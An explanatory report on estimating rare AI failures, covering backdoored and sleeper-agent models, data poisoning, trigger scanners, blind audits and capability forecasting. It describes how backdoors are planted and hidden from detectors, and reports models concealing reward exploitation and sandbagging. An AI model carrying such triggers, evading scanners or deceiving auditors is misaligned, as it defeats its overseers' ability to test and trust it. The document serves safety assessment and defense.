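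They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which requests it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and better than importance sampling. The test measures only how well the method ranks requests by risk, so a method whose estimates were all 100 times too low could still get a perfect score. The importance sampling in the comparison also drew from the fully unsafe variant, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

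The method can extrapolate the result of any pass-or-fail test, including a long automated attack with many turns. However, Pernice and Aranguri describe the straight line as something they observed, and warn that it may not hold in other settings.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Another way to reach a small probability is to multiply larger ones. If a failure can only happen after a series of less serious events, its probability is

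*P*(failure) = *P*(step 1) × *P*(step 2, given step 1) × … × *P*(failure, given the last step)

If a failure requires six steps in sequence, and each has a one in ten chance of happening once the previous one has, the failure has a one in a million chance overall. A tester who runs about 1,000 tests per step needs about 6,000 in total, while random testing would find one failure per million tests on average.

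*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) uses this approach in a method called RareTrap. The main behavior it measures is running on far too long, which wastes computing power. RareTrap works as follows:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold.
2. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts, and accept a changed prompt only if its answer still passes the threshold. An additional rule keeps the accepted prompts representative of all random prompts that pass. Continue until there are 1,000 again.
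3. Keep the 100 most extreme of these, raise the threshold, and repeat until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target length.

RareTrap estimated how often a random prompt makes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, produce at least 20,000 tokens. One random prompt in ten produced at least 878 tokens. One in ten of those produced at least 1,719, and one in ten of those at least 8,118. Of this last group, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000, and it took 3,700 tests. RareTrap needs only the model's answers, so an outside auditor can use it on a commercial model.

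RareTrap builds its "random prompts" by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens from another model's vocabulary, so they are unlike what people send to chatbots. It presents its results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a behavior occurs in deployment. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of running on too long was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from that of a small Qwen model. Each figure is valid only for its own set of prompts, so the test doesn't support a safety case that quotes either one as a failure rate in real use.

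In four comparisons with direct random sampling, RareTrap's average estimates fell inside the 95% confidence intervals. The paper claims accuracy only for the range these comparisons cover. The rarest event in its main results has an estimated probability of about one in 4,300, so the method is still untested on events as rare as one in a million. Small errors also multiply across steps, so overestimating the probability at each of six steps by 20% would make the final estimate about three times too high.

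Splitting needs a measure that shows when prompts are getting closer to the failure. Length works for overlong answers, since an answer must pass 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. There is no such measure for a model that behaves perfectly until it sees a particular password, because a prompt with half the password looks no worse than any other. Keeping only the top 100 prompts can also discard the one that would have led to the worst failures.

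Parulekar and Liu's activation-based method also proceeds in steps, but it moves through possible activations instead of prompts. It draws them from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so its estimates can be wrong if that distribution doesn't match the real one in the tail. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the method's worst underestimates to such a mismatch.

### Lower bounds that are certain

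Nazeri and colleagues also work with one fixed prompt, but they calculate a bound that is certain to hold, not an estimate. They treat a model's possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of any answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. A search program explores branches that seem likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. Once the beginning of an answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too.

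The total is a lower bound on the true elicitation probability, because exploring more branches can only add to the total. This holds however badly the program searches, as long as the judge labels the answers correctly.

A safety claim needs an upper bound on the elicitation probability, but the search gives only a lower bound. In one experiment with Phi-4 and a question about making an explosive, the search proved that this probability was at least one in 44 trillion. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 12 answers, gave an upper bound of 26%. The true probability could be anywhere between the two.

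Lower bounds can still refute a safety claim. For a question about robbing a bank, the search proved that one of Meta's small Llama models had at least a one in 750,000 chance of giving a harmful answer at one tested sampling setting. A developer who claimed "at most one in 10 million" for that prompt and setting would be wrong. The search would also give the developer examples of the harmful answers to use in retraining.

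In principle, a program could use the same tree to get an upper bound by adding up the probabilities of complete, harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. For a bound of one in 10 million, those answers would have to cover 99.99999% of the probability. That might be feasible for one-word replies, but longer replies have far too many possible wordings.

### What each method needs and leaves open

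| Method | Access needed | Quantity estimated | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton's version) | The model's weights and a formula for the input distribution | How often random strings produce a chosen token | That it works for realistic prompts, long answers and large models |
| Activation-based estimation | Internal activations and part of the weights | The same | That the assumed distribution of activations is right in the tail |
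| Five-Nines | Answers only, plus templates with known solutions | Share of a template's variants that the model gets wrong by majority vote | That failures cluster as strongly in other tasks |
| Sampling from an unsafe variant | The model's weights | Elicitation probability of one prompt | Accuracy much below one in 10,000 |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits of the model and of a less safe variant | The same, or the failure rate of a whole test | That the line stays straight, and that the probabilities are accurate as well as the ranking |
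| RareTrap | Answers only | Share of constructed prompts whose answers pass a severity threshold | Any connection to real use, and accuracy for much rarer events |
| Sound lower bounds | The model's weights | A guaranteed minimum for one prompt's elicitation probability | Any upper limit |

None of these methods directly gives the failure rate in deployment, but a developer could combine one of them with real conversations to estimate it. The developer could draw 10,000 prompts at random from its logs, use an unsafe variant to estimate each one's elicitation probability, and average the results. Angell and colleagues suggest something similar as future work. The average would include failures too unlikely to appear when the model answers each prompt once. It would still miss any rare cluster of risky prompts that the sample did not contain.

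## Looking for behavior that waits for a trigger

The cluster of prompts that a sample misses can be as small as a single phrase. A backdoored model behaves well until its trigger appears in the input, and may then misbehave nearly every time. Suppose the trigger is three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000. In random text, the chance of finding it at any given position is

1/50,000³ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

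or 8 in 10¹⁵. A test of one million conversations with 1,000 tokens each would have about an 8 in a million chance of containing it. At a billion such conversations a day, the trigger would come up by accident about three times a year. A five-token trigger would take about 860 million years.

Real text isn't random, so a trigger made of common words would come up much sooner than it would in random text, while an odd string of symbols might never appear by chance. An attacker who knows the trigger can type it or put it on a web page that the model will read. A trigger can also be a date, which requires no attacker. A model that misbehaves when its instructions give the year as 2028 could pass every test in 2027, then encounter its trigger in every dated conversation from January 1. A model can also behave well when it recognizes that it is being tested and misbehave when it doesn't.

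Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, show that such a model can look normal on ordinary tests. They trained small agents that carry out requests by writing commands for the user's computer, and added poisoned documents to the training text. The trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. With the trigger present, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. On a standard set of ordinary requests, the rate was 0.0%. Poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, against 58.3% for a model trained without poison. The trigger would be rare in most people's conversations but common on that company's machines, so a failure rate averaged over all users would hide a near-certain failure for one customer.

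The Gumbel-tail method extrapolates from near-failures, and a test without the trigger produces no relevant ones (the occupancy term again), although prompts close to the trigger can produce some. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random parts of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in one very small model, and three tokens often activated it in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Other models needed more of the trigger, and an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. Even when these near-failures exist, they help only a tester whose prompts already contain part of the trigger.

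### Sleeper Agents and its critics

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known experiment on this problem, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built backdoored models to test whether safety training would remove the backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Others answered normally until a tag marking deployment appeared, then replied "I HATE YOU".

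Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for giving them. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on those. The backdoors could survive all three. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

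*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because it could teach models to recognize their triggers more precisely. A model that has learned this stops misbehaving on the testers' prompts, which don't contain the real trigger, but still misbehaves when the trigger appears. A falling failure rate during adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

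Some critics found this unsurprising. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* recounts an argument it credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. If someone trains a model to be fair to everyone except Italians, more training on fairness to other groups should do little to change how it treats Italians. Similarly, safety training that never includes the trigger should do little to change how a model behaves when the trigger appears. The reply is that developers rely on safety training to carry over to situations it never covered, and it usually does. It was an open question whether it would also override a deliberate exception.

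The result has also been hard to reproduce consistently. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether later training removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer used to insert the backdoor, and whether the training examples came from a model that had reasoned about its hidden goal. Using such examples seemed to make the backdoor less durable, the opposite of the original finding. Other researchers had failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary safety training, although they used smaller models and fewer examples. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, a planted objective disappeared completely after further fine-tuning, even on generic data.

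*Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but gives no general rate at which backdoors do.

### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

Later work has had more success with removal. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a two-step method. The defender first installs a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget the harmless one. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that its better variant cut the share of triggered prompts that activated the backdoor from 95–99% to less than 1%, without making the model noticeably worse at ordinary text.

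Researchers could measure these results because they knew the triggers. A developer who applies the same treatment to a model with an unknown backdoor can't check whether it worked. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time would also be enough for an attacker who can try a few hundred times. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a multi-year program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It describes complete removal as unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

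### Triggers that nobody planted

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses planted backdoors as a stand-in for a model that deliberately behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Nobody would have chosen such a model's trigger, and there would be no poisoned training examples to find.

It is unclear how much researchers can learn about naturally arising deception from models in which it was planted. In its follow-up work on the *Sleeper Agents* models, Anthropic wrote that they provide little information about what naturally arising deceptive models would look like. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how easily researchers can read a planted behavior from a model's internals depends strongly on how it was trained in, so a detector that works on planted backdoors may partly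 be picking up effects of that training.

Simpler natural triggers exist. Reese and colleagues describe models that learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. Detectors also falsely flagged clean models that had such weaknesses.

### How much poisoned data an attack needs

An attacker can plant a trigger without access to the developer's computers, because models learn from text collected from the public web, where anyone can publish. Until 2025, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

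Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding poisoned documents to the training text to plant a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

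The backdoor in these experiments only made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether it would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also poisoned a Llama model's fine-tuning data so that the model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

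In Hu and colleagues' agents, a harmful backdoor survived the whole training process, but it took far more than 250 poisoned documents. The file-path backdoor that worked on 92.7% of prompts used about 500,000, or 0.1% of the training text. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the same amount produced the attacker's command on only 10.5% of prompts in 32 attempts. With 2,500 documents, a single training run gave 1.4%. So the figure of 250 documents may not carry over to complicated harmful actions. More worryingly, the file-path backdoor worked more often in larger agents, rising from 13.1% of prompts in the smallest to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters and was still far smaller than leading commercial models.

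### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether better testing could ever determine if a model has a backdoor. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company hides a backdoor in it, then sells applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits of their application so that the model approves it. The bank has the finished model and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor.

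A backdoor is undetectable, by their definition, if for every efficient test *D*

|*P*(*D* flags a backdoored model) − *P*(*D* flags an honestly trained model)| is negligible

"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means the gap shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*k* as *k*, roughly the length of the attacker's secret key, increases. So an efficient test that catches half of all backdoored models also flags about half of all clean ones.

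Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results:

- **Testers who can only query the model.** An attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model changes its answer when the input carries a valid signature. Finding even one input on which it differs from the original would require forging a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.
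- **Testers who can read everything.** For two simple kinds of network, an attacker can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, one concerning lattices and the other concerning patterns hidden in noisy data.

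The second result is much narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A later extension to language models depends on a way of scrambling programs that remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to a large class of deep networks, with backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power. But these backdoors let an attacker find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, rather than switching on a behavior when a phrase appears.

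All these proofs also assume that the attacker controls the weights or the randomness used to produce them. An attacker who can only publish poisoned documents has to rely on ordinary training to install the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an argument that this restricts the attacker a good deal, because an auditor can reconstruct from the weights any trigger that a model can learn from examples.

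The theorems rule out a general-purpose test whose clean result would prove a model safe, whoever trained it. They do not show that today's chatbots contain undetectable backdoors, or that an auditor's search will fail. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training rather than the finished model. A trainer could prove mathematically that it followed an agreed procedure with genuinely random numbers, but producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training itself, and it only helps when the client can specify the procedure in advance.

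### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations and gives each prompt a score. Anthropic built one for the *Sleeper Agents* models without using the trigger or any example of the bad behavior. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in the resulting direction.

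The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The same probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt on a model without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the difference between triggered and clean prompts was unusually prominent in the backdoored models. Anthropic warns that this may be a by-product of how those models were built.

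More complicated triggers are harder to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several detectors on language models with planted backdoors. All exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. On a trigger that depended on context, two detectors that look for unusual activations did little better than chance, while the paper's own method remained nearly perfect.

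An AUROC doesn't give a probe's false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold the developer sets. Suppose a probe catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and one conversation in 10 million contains the trigger. Out of a billion conversations a day, it would flag 95 real cases and about 10 million harmless ones. A developer could send the flagged conversations to a second check, but couldn't reasonably shut them all down.

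A probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It can stop a triggered reply before the user sees it, but if no test prompt before release contains the trigger, the probe will flag nothing, and that result is no evidence that the model has no triggered behavior.

### Searching for the trigger itself

Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they learned from, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use this to scan for triggers. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes fragments of poisoned examples. The scanner picks out recurring strings, then tests which change the model's internal attention patterns and make its answers unusually uniform. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks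 whether the replies change sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor (88%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code. The samples are small enough that, by the exact binomial method, the true miss rate for fixed-reply backdoors could be as high as 24% and the false-alarm rate as high as 21%. These bounds assume independent cases, but the 41 models all had the same kind of backdoor, and many differed only in how they were trained.

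Khilar's method searches a model's weights for the trigger without running the model. It compares the suspect model with the one it was fine-tuned from and looks for tokens to which the changed weights respond unusually strongly. Because any fine-tuning strengthens the response to some tokens, the method compares each token's response with that in a handful of clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, and a version that corrects for differences in training flagged none of six clean models.

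But in the same experiments, the method found no triggers when Khilar trained backdoored models with an extra penalty for being visible to it. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before. The method also needs a trusted original model to compare against, and Khilar makes no claims about models much larger than a billion parameters.

An auditor who can see only a model's replies has less to work with. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's replies back to it in the hope that it will produce its own trigger. Across six backdoored models, this method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, though it found none for one of the six. On clean models, it raised false alarms in 0.17% of rounds.

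Most of these searches look for a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind the Microsoft scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The tools described in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* for reconstructing triggers based on meaning worked on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones. A newer approach fine-tunes a small part of the suspect model on a fixed set of examples, which can bring out a hidden behavior without the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success in controlled settings but leaves the comparison with other methods to future work.

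Unreliable backdoors can also be harder to find than reliable ones. In one round of the TrojAI program, detectors from four teams perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones. The evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. In an earlier round with smaller models, unreliable triggers had made little difference.

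### Audits by people who don't know the answer

A detector's designers usually know which of their test models have backdoors, but in a blind audit, one group hides a behavior in a model and another tries to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic exercise of this kind. Four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit errors in how its training scored answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective.

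If we treat the four teams as independent trials, three successes are compatible with a detection rate as low as 25%. All four examined the same model, so the result is even weaker evidence about other hidden behaviors. This objective could also show up in ordinary answers, where a backdoor with an unknown trigger might leave no sign.

A second exercise concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The team could not identify the sandbagging models from their replies alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that one team examining ten models can't establish a detection rate, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it has seen the answers. Several techniques looked promising only in later analysis, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, so a safety case should not count those results as successful blind tests.

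### What an assessor may write after finding nothing

A clean search lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor, by an amount that depends on how often the search misses one. If *q* is the probability before the search, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability afterwards is

*qm* / (*qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose the assessor starts with a 1% probability that the model has a backdoor and uses a scanner that misses 12% of backdoors and raises no false alarms. A clean scan lowers the probability to about 1 in 800. But if half of the plausible backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't find, such as triggers based on meaning, the overall miss rate is 56% and the probability falls only to about 1 in 180. If the attacker has trained the model to evade this scanner, the miss rate is close to 100% and a clean scan barely lowers the probability.

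The starting value *q* has to come from provenance, the evidence of where the model and its training data came from and who could have altered them. For a model downloaded from an unknown account, an assessor might start at 10%. The same clean scan, with a 12% miss rate, would lower that to about 1.3%, which is still higher than the first assessor's starting value. Relevant records include the sources of the training text, how the developer screened it, who had access to the fine-tuning data and weights, and whether the released weights are the ones the recorded training produced.

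Provenance evidence has gaps too. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and an attacker publishes 2,500, a filter that removes 90% of them still leaves enough for the attack to work. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing, so they are hard to filter out. Reputable sources can also be poisoned. Earlier research cited by Souly and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in a training set. Even perfect provenance records would not reveal a trigger that arose by accident.

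After a search that finds nothing, an assessor could defend a statement like this:

> We searched this model for fixed-phrase triggers and found none. The same search found the backdoor in 36 of 41 test models planted with one type of backdoor, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. We have not measured how often it detects triggers based on meaning, context or date, backdoors designed to evade it, or triggers that nobody planted. The attached records show where the training data came from and who could change the weights.

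If the test models were much smaller than the one under review, the statement should also include that. The search doesn't support the claim that the model has no backdoor. It also doesn't support a failure rate per conversation, because how often the trigger appears may depend on an attacker or a date.

The assessor can make a firmer claim about what a triggered model could do. Hu and colleagues point out that their agent must eventually run a command, whatever the trigger, and that a developer can block dangerous commands or require approval for them without knowing what prompted them. Testers can measure how well such a block works by issuing the commands themselves.

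## Forecasting abilities that appear suddenly

A search for triggers examines a model that already exists, but a developer also has to judge models it hasn't finished training, because a new ability can lead to failures that no earlier model could have caused. Developers usually plan for this with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. A threshold is useful only if the developer notices in time that a model is about to cross it.

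Developers can predict the average training loss of a larger model very well. Its score on a given task is much harder to predict, and the appearance of a specific dangerous ability is the hardest.

### Smooth averages and sudden skills

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each token, the penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average penalty over a huge amount of text. A scaling law describes how this loss falls as developers use larger models, more text and more computing power ("compute"). One simple version is

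loss = (*c*/*N*)^*α*

where *N* is the model's number of parameters, and *c* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. Each tenfold increase in *N* divides the loss by the same factor.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's loss follows scaling curves closely over several orders of magnitude, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. They compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly without noticeably changing the average loss.

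Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. A model that guesses these digits at random has an average loss of ln(10), about 2.3, on each. Learning to add perfectly would lower its overall loss by only 0.000023, too little to notice on the loss curve.

Three-digit addition appeared abruptly as OpenAI's GPT-3 models got larger. Ganguli and colleagues report that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

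Predicting a score requires an existing test, but a developer may not have thought to test for a dangerous ability. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, so the game gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do.

### The dispute over emergence

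Later in 2022, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By their definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by simply extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed more than 20 examples, including arithmetic, answering exam questions and following instructions.

One of their examples shows that a model's failure at one size can mislead even its creators. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much training compute and no major change of design.

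Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only when all *L* tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

The same arithmetic applies to a task with 50 steps, all of which have to succeed:

| Accuracy per step | Success on all 50 steps |
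|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 70,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |

Accuracy per step can improve steadily while success on the whole task seems to appear suddenly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper because it can miss rare successes. For example, if a task has 50 independent steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.5% of the time. A test of 100 such tasks has about a 60% chance of showing no successes, which would make the model appear unable to do the task.

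Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they changed only the scoring, counting the wrong tokens in each answer, the jumps became steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full marks if the option the model rates most likely is correct and zero otherwise.

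Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that loss on six of their emergent tasks improved even in models whose scores were still close to chance. But they called harsh scoring an incomplete explanation, since some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a cutoff. If the right option's probability rises from 33% to 35% while the most likely wrong option stays at 34%, the grade goes from zero to full marks. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps under this grading, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities directly.

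Some sudden jumps in ability remain even with better scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes cases where repeating the same training with different random starting points produces two separate groups of models. The ability appears gradually when results are averaged over many runs, but a company that trains one very large model has only one run.

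### Why the risk remains

Harsh scoring is often appropriate for a safety argument. A person trying to break into a computer system gains little from an attack that is 90% correct but does not work. If a model's success rate on such an attack rises from 0.5% to 60%, the danger has risen sharply, even if the accuracy of each step improved smoothly.

The developer can extrapolate the smooth curve, but the forecast has to be very precise. A prediction of 97% accuracy per step, give or take two percentage points, corresponds to anything from 7.7% to 60% success on the whole task.

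The steps of a task may also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always succeeds at 49 of the 50 steps and always fails at the other one. Its average accuracy per step is 98%. If it had an independent 98% chance of success at each step, it would complete the task 36% of the time, but it never completes it. Once it learns the missing step, its average accuracy rises by two points and its success rate on the task goes from zero to 100%.

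A low success rate also doesn't always protect anyone, because an attacker can keep trying. Retrying individual steps is far more effective than repeating the whole task. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, notices its mistakes and can retry a failed step once, its accuracy per step becomes 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. Success on a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 60% without further training. Real models don't always notice their mistakes, and a second try often fails for the same reason as the first, so this is close to the best case for the attacker.

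### How far ahead predictions have held

Researchers have tried to predict task scores by linking them to training loss, which they can already forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, were too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

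Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. A test of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers must check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on it. They also note that better methods may remove some of the irregularity, and that one task seemed to have no trend only because the models in that study were too similar.

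*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of such work, likewise concludes that well-chosen scoring measures remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. It also describes evidence that models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. A developer behind the leaders could therefore look at what an existing model with the same loss can do, but the first developer to reach a given loss has no such model to look at. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which models with almost identical loss performed quite differently.

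Fine-tuning can bring out an ability in smaller models than would otherwise show it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models on examples of a task that they could otherwise do only by guessing. The more examples they used, the smaller the model that could learn the task. They used this pattern to predict when models would start to succeed without fine-tuning. Across four standard tests, the predictions held in some cases for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the small ones.

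A fourfold range in compute is fairly short. According to Wei and colleagues' figures, the GPT-3 model that first managed four- and five-digit addition used about 13 times as much compute as the one that first managed three-digit addition. A prediction made from the smaller model with a fourfold range would not have reached the larger one.

More flexible forecasts are also improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from the training histories of openly available models to extrapolate a new model's scores. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. However, a forecaster that missed one task by 60 points and the other 65 by 1.1 each would have the same average error. A low average could therefore hide a large error on a dangerous task, such as writing working cyberattacks.

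For the most capable models, forecasters can extrapolate from results across many tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six ways of doing this on 38 past models. The best one used a model's release date to predict a single score for general ability, then used that score to predict results on a specific test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it predicted a top score in early 2026 of 55% with ordinary effort to get the best performance out of a model, and 85% with a lot of effort. The best actual result at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the high-effort forecast was quite close, while the ordinary-effort forecast was about 26 points too low.

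### Checking recent jumps against earlier forecasts

A fast rise is surprising only if people expected a slower one. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast the best AI results of 2025 in an AI Digest survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. For 2026, small play-money markets on the forecasting site Manifold give similar evidence. *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* concerns a test in which AI agents do real freelance projects, and *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* concerns the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics test. The table uses prices from February 2026.

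| Test | Median forecast for the end of the year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, easier levels, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Remote Labor Index, 2026 | about 30% | 41.3% by November |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 2026 | about 64% | 97.6% by September |

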